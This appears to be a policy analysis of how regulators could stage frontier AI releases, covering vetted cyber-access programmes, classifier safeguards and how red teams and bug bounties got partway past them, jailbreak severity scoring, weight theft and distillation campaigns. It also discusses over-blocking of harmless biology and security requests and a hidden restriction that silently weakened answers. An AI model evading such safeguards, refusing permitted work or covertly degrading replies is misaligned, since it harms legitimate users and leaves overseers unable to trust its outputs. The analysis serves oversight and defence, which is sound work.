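| *Certified Safe* | Gates from planning to a named deployment | Agreed experiments, partly repeated by the regulator | A federal AI agency | Another kind of deployment needs its own certification |
| Belfield | Possible approval of training, then one release gate | Independent tests | A national regulator | No series of wider releases |
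| Toh and Jain | Three permanent tiers | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety | An independent evaluation body | Better safety evidence widens access within a tier |
| Anthropic and Amodei | Checks before release; a wait before a model helps build its successor | Mandatory tests and risk assessments | The developer, subject to government power to block | The wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days |
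| FRONTIER Act | Decisions on internal use and deployment | The developer's assessments, audits, outside verification of the largest firms | The developer, under its published framework | A substantial modification calls for a new risk assessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Graduated restrictions after release | Incidents and credible signs of risk | Secretary of Homeland Security | None; the measures only narrow access |

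*Certified Safe* comes closest to staged authorization, because a developer would need the agency's permission to move beyond the deployment on its card. Toh and Jain would widen access as evidence improves, but only up to the limit set by a model's tier. Anderljung and colleagues would relax restrictions mainly because time had passed without bad news. Belfield proposes a single approval followed by oversight. The power to block in Anthropic's framework likewise concerns whether a release may go ahead. The FRONTIER Act's framework rules let the developer decide whether to widen a release.

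A regulator could turn the *Certified Safe* process into a staged one by adding the advance planning used in adaptive licensing. Heron's certification plan would cover both the partner stage and the public stage from the start. It would list the requirements the model had to meet before any partner used it, the requirements the developer would test during the four-month partner stage, and the results that would rule out public release. The partner card would expire at the end of that stage unless the agency renewed it. Because the model would not change between the two cards, many of the original test results would still apply, and the agency could spend most of its time on what the new users might do differently.

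## Limiting who may use the model

If a deployment card limited Heron to 50 partners, someone would still have to choose them. The choice depends on whether the limit is meant to test the model with a small number of people or to give defenders of computer systems a head start over attackers.

If a partner stage is meant to test a model, the regulator should choose partners whose work resembles that of later customers, though vetted users will reveal little about misuse. It can end the stage once it has learned enough. If the stage is meant to give defenders a head start, the regulator should choose the organisations whose fixes protect the most people, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems, and continue until the fixes are in place or attackers have caught up. A head start could fail even without any incidents if most of the flaws are still unfixed when the stage ends.

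### The case for differential access

Differential access means deciding who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The argument for it is that both sides need the same skills, so giving everyone a model that finds security flaws would also arm criminals. Withholding the model from everyone would only delay attackers, because they can use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier or steal a better one, and an intelligence service can build its own. Defenders who followed the rules would then have nothing comparable.

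The developer should admit defenders first and be more selective the more dangerous the model is. It might promote a weak model to anyone who protects a network. For a stronger model, it would check users' identities and control which functions each user could access. It would refuse almost everyone access to the most dangerous models, but a government agency could still use one to test hospitals' defenses with simulated attacks, without giving the hospitals access.

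How early an organisation gets access depends on how much others rely on it and whether it can keep the model safe. These criteria often conflict. For example, a small water company may serve a whole town but have nobody on its staff who could stop a thief from using its account.

The argument works only if developers can tell defenders from attackers, defenders use the time they gain, and attackers lack an equally good tool. Two programmes that began or expanded in 2026 provide some evidence on all three conditions.

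### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

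In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Independent experts disagreed about the restriction. The programmer Simon Willison endorsed it on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

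The published results count against Schneier but don't settle the matter. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, the comparison doesn't show how well competitors' models would have done. The update also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. This is stronger evidence, but it concerns carrying out attacks more than finding flaws.

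### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April 2026 with its standard safeguards, and relaxed them for vetted defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 7 May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for people who protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For vetted users, GPT-5.5 provides a working exploit and a test server to try it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and tries it on a local test service.

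Vetted users of GPT-5.5 still cannot get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. The programme's partners include Cisco, Intel and the security firm Snyk. OpenAI said early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, but it published no figures with the announcement, so the programme is more useful as an example of how to divide access than as evidence of the effects.

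### How vetting works

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October, security professionals who want fewer restrictions have been able to apply for one of three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. The rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

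| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks the middle tier blocks |
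| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

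These checks establish identity and competence much better than intent. Applicants attest to their own security measures, such as background checks on staff, and in-house teams confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance, so a dishonest firm with genuine certificates could pass.

Approval covers work on the user's own organisation's systems. A firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and doing so without permission is grounds for removal. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its user limit, it loses the relaxed safeguards in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

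The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks. For an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for Defense Access and none for Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, monitoring is the main protection left once a criminal has passed the vetting for Red Team Access or stolen an account approved for it.

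Vetting also has to become more reliable as a programme grows. If Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations for Red Team Access and each used all 75 places, 75,000 people would have access. At the rate assumed earlier, of one potential serious criminal in 10,000 people, an unvetted group of that size would include seven or eight such criminals, and vetting would have to exclude nearly all of them.

### Whether defenders used the time

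Within about a month, some 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, based on a survey of only some of the partners.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly. The best public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scans this software separately, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which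 had not been independently checked, and had repaired 629 flaws, about one for every eight reports.

Repairs have been slow since the summer. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 repairs in early September, which implies that maintainers have completed roughly 100 a month since. At that pace, they would need more than three years to deal with the other 4,458 reports. The estimate is crude because some reports are mistaken and some repairs go unannounced.

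VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more pessimistic. It counts only 217 repairs, based on entry statuses in Anthropic's public ledger, and compares them with all 37,966 possible flaws. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. But VulnCheck also found that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In Garrity's sample, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Some of the backlog may therefore be unimportant, but somebody still has to read it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

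Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. The flaws may have been repaired in time, or attackers may have had no use for most of them, so the figure is weak evidence that Glasswing works. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The second premise is therefore only half true. Defenders used the time to find flaws, but repairs fell far behind. Extending the partners' exclusive access would lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws, and that list would be valuable to a thief. Giving maintainers more help would probably achieve more than extending access. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it consists of credits for Claude, and the scarcest resource is people who can judge a report and test a repair.

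### How long the lead lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may already have had one. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released a month after Glasswing began, performed roughly on par with Mythos in cyberattack benchmarks. OpenAI said it had not designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which had been on general sale since April. So the public probably had a model with similar underlying skills about two weeks after Glasswing began, though with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

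From then on, the defenders' lead depended less on Anthropic's choice of partners than on whether criminals could get past its competitor's safeguards. A head start can still help, because many criminals use whatever is easiest. But one company's restraint gives defenders little extra time if another sells a comparable model with weaker protection. This is a good argument for a regulator that applies the same rule to every developer, although its authority would not cover foreign companies or weights already downloaded.

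### Who is left out

Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which could already afford excellent security teams. A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it, which is the usual defence of this choice and a good reason to start with the makers of shared software. But starting there does little for a hospital with obsolete equipment and a badly configured network. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools.

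Small organisations could benefit without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a suggested repair or a security alert. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. The provider would still need to verify that customers own the code they submit, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software would help an attacker.

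Foreign defenders had reason to complain at first, because all the launch partners were American. The June expansion partly met this objection. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. But the US government now takes part in every review for Specialized Access, so a foreign electricity company's application depends partly on American officials. These officials may be better than a developer at recognising a hostile state's front company, but they may also refuse a legitimate defender for diplomatic reasons, which would not stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in its systems.

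Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, the tier in which the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 test tasks. Anthropic has a reason for this limit, since a person working alone can hardly provide the controlled devices and staff checks it requires of companies. But the limit also makes Anthropic's claims harder to test. Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details behind its results and expected the public to trust it. A regulator could reserve places in each stage for evaluators it chooses, and let them work at a supervised site if their own security is inadequate.

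### Who chooses the partners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access is valuable commercially as well as for defence. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, so competitors without access had to build their products with weaker models. Anthropic also has a financial reason to prefer large customers, because once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million that it produced.

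As long as access is limited, someone has to choose who gets it. Anthropic's October rules are fairer than the April selection because applicants can see the criteria and reapply after seven days. The company still makes most of the decisions, though it suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. Letting officials choose, as they did with the first partners for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, would remove the commercial motive but create opportunities for political favouritism. Whoever chooses should have to publish the criteria, give rejected applicants written reasons and allow an appeal to someone else.

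## Withholding dangerous capabilities

If a company withholds a model's most dangerous abilities, it can offer the rest to everyone without choosing who gets access. Heron's public stage works this way, with advanced biology and cyberattack skills blocked. How well this protects the public depends on whether the model has lost the dangerous abilities, still has them behind a barrier, or only lacks the tools to use them.

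### Removing, blocking and disconnecting

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data. It can also train the finished model further to erase what it has learned, which is called unlearning. Successful removal is the strongest protection, because users have no safeguard to get around and anyone who steals the weights does not get the ability. But the biology behind a vaccine overlaps with the biology behind a weapon, so removal also makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, and the developer can't simply switch the ability back on for those it trusts.

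Removal is also hard to prove, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability without showing it. To win approval, the developer should have to show that skilled testers cannot restore the ability by fine-tuning the model or giving it the missing documents. Even then, a model may infer what its training data left out. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task.

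Blocking leaves the ability in the weights and tries to stop users from reaching it. The simplest method is to train the model to refuse, but some harmful requests still get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, without outside safeguards, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas. Fable 5 did no better with its classifiers running (96.94%), presumably because the classifiers cover only a few of those areas.

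A developer that relies on classifiers to block dangerous requests would have to show how much time and skill an attacker needs to get past them, and what users can still get from the weaker model that answers blocked requests. It would also have to show that the weights are safe from theft, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Securing the weights may be the hardest part. Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biology skills, for example by stealing the weights.

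Disconnecting a model means denying it ways to act, such as internet access or the ability to run code. The developer can also refuse to let customers fine-tune the model. Anyone with API access can connect the model's answers to their own tools, so the developer would have to test it with the best software that customers could attach. The developer would also have to show that the isolation holds in practice, which it did not in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents.

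Unlike the other two methods, disconnection can limit abilities that nobody knew about at the time of approval. A developer can remove or block only the abilities it has thought of. For example, a biology classifier won't stop a model from manipulating financial markets, but a model that can't send messages or place orders can't manipulate them by itself. However, disconnection doesn't stop a person from acting on dangerous information in the model's answers.

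### How Fable 5 blocks requests

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. To check for cyberattacks, a small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the request. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated red team, with an emphasis on long autonomous tasks.

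At launch, if a request in Anthropic's apps was blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice of the change. Blocked API requests returned a refusal and a reason, unless the developer had arranged for another model to take over.

Falling back to a weaker model withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. In a test of writing working exploits for flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the fallback withheld most of the ability. But in a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. If a regulator thought this second skill was too dangerous for the public, blocking it in Fable 5 would achieve little as long as Opus 4.8 answered instead.

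In another exploit-writing test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. A regulator should therefore also ask how much of a task the model can finish before the classifiers flag the run.

Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. In a separate test, Anthropic had an AI agent try to get each model to complete short offensive tasks, and the agent could start again whenever a safeguard stopped it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they lacked the API access needed to automate their attacks heavily. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none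 successful.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned that these times were a poor measure of the safeguards' strength because the testing window was compressed.

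### The safety margin

Because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks on networks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until the company can better restrict access to trustworthy users |
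| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, because a classifier that stopped only clearly harmful requests would miss disguised harmful ones. The margin also makes small failures less dangerous, since a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless requests.

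The margin can block many harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are harmful. A narrow classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or 999. A wider one catches 99 but wrongly blocks 10%, or 9,990. The wider classifier therefore blocks 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. That would be worthwhile to prevent a power cut across a region, but not to prevent a defaced website.

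Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for earlier models. In its launch announcement, the company reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, so it does not show how often the classifiers were wrong. The average also hides large differences between users. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which made it nearly useless to biologists, though most programmers would seldom have noticed.

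The usual test for excessive caution would not have revealed this. In one version of that test, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but harmless requests, but a request presumably does not count as refused if a weaker model answers it. To learn how much the margin hinders legitimate users, a regulator would have to measure how often requests fall back to a weaker model in each profession or field.

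In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing earlier was probably better for most customers, because they could use the model for everything else in the meantime.

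Under staged authorization, narrowing the margin would need its own expansion decision, since it gives existing users new abilities. The developer would have to show that the new classifier flagged fewer harmless requests and still caught the dangerous ones. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but a regulator would want to know how often it failed to.

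The margin can also grow. After the government forced Fable 5's withdrawal in June over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged ordinary programming work more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (2026) noted that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. If a company widens the margin after every incident and nobody presses the company to narrow it, the model will gradually become less useful.

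### Grading a jailbreak

A regulator needs to know how serious a jailbreak is to respond to it sensibly. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, the established severity score for software flaws.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make the public version of Heron uncover flaws in hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Only a few human experts could find these flaws, and no other available model can. The method works on pumps from several makers but on nothing else, and a skilled user needs about 40 attempts. The researcher tells only the company. Under the draft, the case would score roughly as follows:

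| Criterion | What it measures | Heron's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4, the maximum, because it gives expert-level help with potentially severe results |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Low, because it covers several products of one kind |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort a working attack takes | Low, because it takes skill and many attempts |
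| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the method | 0, because a trusted person has kept it confidential |

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it here because patients' lives depend on the pumps. If someone posted the method online, the discoverability score would jump from zero to the maximum, even though the model had not changed.

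If a competitor then released a model that found the same flaws for anyone who asked, Heron's capability gain would fall to zero. Under the draft, that would reduce the jailbreak to level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but today every scanner detects it.

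Comparing a model's dangerous capabilities with those of existing tools makes sense in an emergency, because fixing a jailbreak would not stop attackers from getting the same help elsewhere. It is a worse basis for approving models, because the company with the weakest safeguards would in effect set the standard for everyone. Once that company made a capability available, the same capability would no longer count against its competitors. A regulator could avoid this by excluding products that failed its requirements when it assesses what attackers already have.

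People can also disagree about the scores. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Developers have an interest in low scores. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it themselves. The response could then range from a repair to identity checks or an end to public access.

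CNAS's four criteria largely overlap with Anthropic's but include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak produces a single answer, works through a longer conversation or lasts through a long autonomous task. This addition is useful because an attacker who can get one forbidden answer is much less dangerous than one who can direct a model through an entire break-in, and the UK institute's testers had made far more progress on getting single answers than on directing entire break-ins.

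### Restrictions hidden from users

When Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, users saw a notice if a cybersecurity or biology classifier intervened, but not if the model's help with developing frontier AI models was limited. According to the original system card, quoted in *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

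Anthropic's stated worry was that the model would speed up other developers that lacked comparable safeguards. Its reason for hiding the safeguard, as thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that a visible one takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly. This is a reasonable point about security, since an attacker can learn from visible refusals which attempts have failed.

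Researchers still objected strongly. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters frustrating but acceptable, and the hidden restriction damaging. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI work but everyone else could.

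The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that users would see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company kept the restriction itself, partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

The critics were right about disclosure, and a regulator has another reason to insist on it. A staged release is supposed to produce evidence about the model. If a safeguard secretly worsens an answer, the customer will blame the model and won't know to report a mistaken block. An outside evaluator may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. Even if this affects only 0.03% of traffic, the users affected are among those most likely to evaluate models or study their safety.

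A sensible rule would require the company to disclose every restriction in full to the regulator, and to tell users whenever a restriction changes an answer and which category of restriction it is. The company could keep the exact boundary secret from users. It could also keep monitoring for misuse without telling users each time, because monitoring doesn't change the answers.

### Whether to approve a safeguard that can fail

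Anthropic has said it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In a statement during the June dispute, it added that it suspected no provider could currently do so. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle but thinks good defences can make attacks very difficult.

One answer is that a regulator should refuse any model whose safety depends on such a safeguard. The model still has the dangerous ability, and the developer concedes that somebody may gain access to it. A developer that bears the burden of proof cannot meet it with testers' failed attacks, which show only that nobody has broken the safeguard yet. Attackers' methods also improve after approval. CNAS reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, using more effective methods than testers had a few months earlier.

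Commercial pressure might also affect which safeguards a company considers good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The company did real work on safeguards in that time and doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Still, an outsider could not easily tell how much of the change came from better safeguards and how much from a lower standard.

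The opposing view is that demanding perfection would amount to a ban. When officials acted against Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow potential jailbreak, the company replied that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases, according to Fortune (2026). R Street, another think tank, objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. Aircraft regulators, by comparison, approve planes even though engines sometimes fail, based on how often a failure is likely and whether the plane can still land.

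On this view, the regulator should judge how the company copes when the classifier fails. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Its May 2025 safeguards report described combining classifiers with monitoring, a bug bounty and rapid repairs, and warned that the effectiveness of these measures might change over time.

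A regulator could turn these promises into conditions. Independent testers would have to fail to jailbreak the model for a set number of days, on tasks the regulator had chosen beforehand. How the regulator defines failure matters, because the UK institute had partial success with Fable 5 in under three days. The company would also have to fix any serious jailbreak by a deadline or return the model to a narrower stage of deployment.

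Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak 60 days after each repair, on average, and the company takes three days to notice and fix it. The model is then exposed for three days in every 63, or about 5% of the time. If the company responded within 12 hours instead, the figure would fall below 1%. These numbers are optimistic, because a careful criminal would use the jailbreak quietly, so the company might take much longer to notice.

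An imperfect safeguard of this kind can still prevent most of the damage from harms that accumulate with use, such as fraud or ordinary hacking, and a regulator could reasonably approve it for them. It is much less reassuring if a single success could start an epidemic, because 12 hours may be all the attacker needs. For abilities that dangerous, the regulator should not accept blocking as the only protection for a public release. It could require the developer to remove the ability or to restrict any model that has it to vetted users.

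## Keeping the model behind an API

A third kind of restriction is to keep the model's weights on computers that the developer or an approved host controls, and let users reach the model only through a website, an app or an API. Vetting and classifiers work only under this restriction, because anyone with a copy of the weights can bypass both.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses that term for the general idea of letting people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from getting around these rules by retraining the model or building their own version. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that customers could reach only through the company's interfaces. OpenAI allowed uses it considered safe, such as picking out keywords,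 banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

### What only a host can do

Hosting gives a developer five powers, and it loses all of them over any copy of the weights that leaves its servers:

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It can record requests and look for misuse | Copies run on private machines and report nothing |
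| Throttle | It can cap the requests from each account | Users are limited only by their own hardware |
| Patch | It can repair a safeguard for everyone at once | Users can keep the old version or delete the safeguard |
| Suspend | It can close the account of someone who breaks the rules | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw | It can switch off one ability or the whole model | Existing copies keep working |

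A staged scheme relies throughout on the developer's ability to log use and restrict access. The regulator needs the logs to decide whether to widen access, and it can risk doing so because the developer can narrow access again. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer narrow access, so the regulator cannot reverse that step.

Releasing the weights to a few recipients first doesn't solve this because, as Shevlane points out, recipients can pass information on. Suppose Heron's developer gave the weights to its 50 partners, and each had a 1% chance of leaking them during the partner stage. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The developer can close a partner's API account if the partner misuses it, but anyone could get a copy of leaked weights.

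Publishing part of a system doesn't help much either. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Shevlane also describes technical locks for downloaded models, such as encrypted weights that need a secret key, but considers them hard to make effective because the user controls the machine.

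### Theft of the weights

Keeping a model behind an API protects its weights only as well as the host secures them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, which lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of protection. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. The ratings come from two unnamed people, but are consistent with Anthropic's own view that a determined state might steal Mythos 5's weights.

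The top security level is meant to withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for it but is still a first revision.

Limiting a stage to a few users gives little protection against theft, since a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model whether it has 300 users or ten million. A regulator should therefore set the security requirement before the internal stage and check it again whenever a new host stores a copy.

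### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had identified campaigns by seven laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These counts are a company's allegations against its competitors, a caution that SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives about the earlier figures.

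People disagree about how much distillation achieves. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these firms' development strategy, and says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. On this view, distillation is useful for starting a model in a new field, but matters less as developers do more of their own reinforcement learning. SCSP notes that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a model's gains came from distillation and how much from the laboratory's own engineering.

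Volume caps are a weak defence whichever side of that dispute is right. According to natolambert, developers' datasets for this kind of training contain on the order of a million prompts. Spread over 24,000 accounts, that is about 42 requests each, which no reasonable cap would block. Heron's partner stage would allow 10 million requests a week, enough for ten such datasets.

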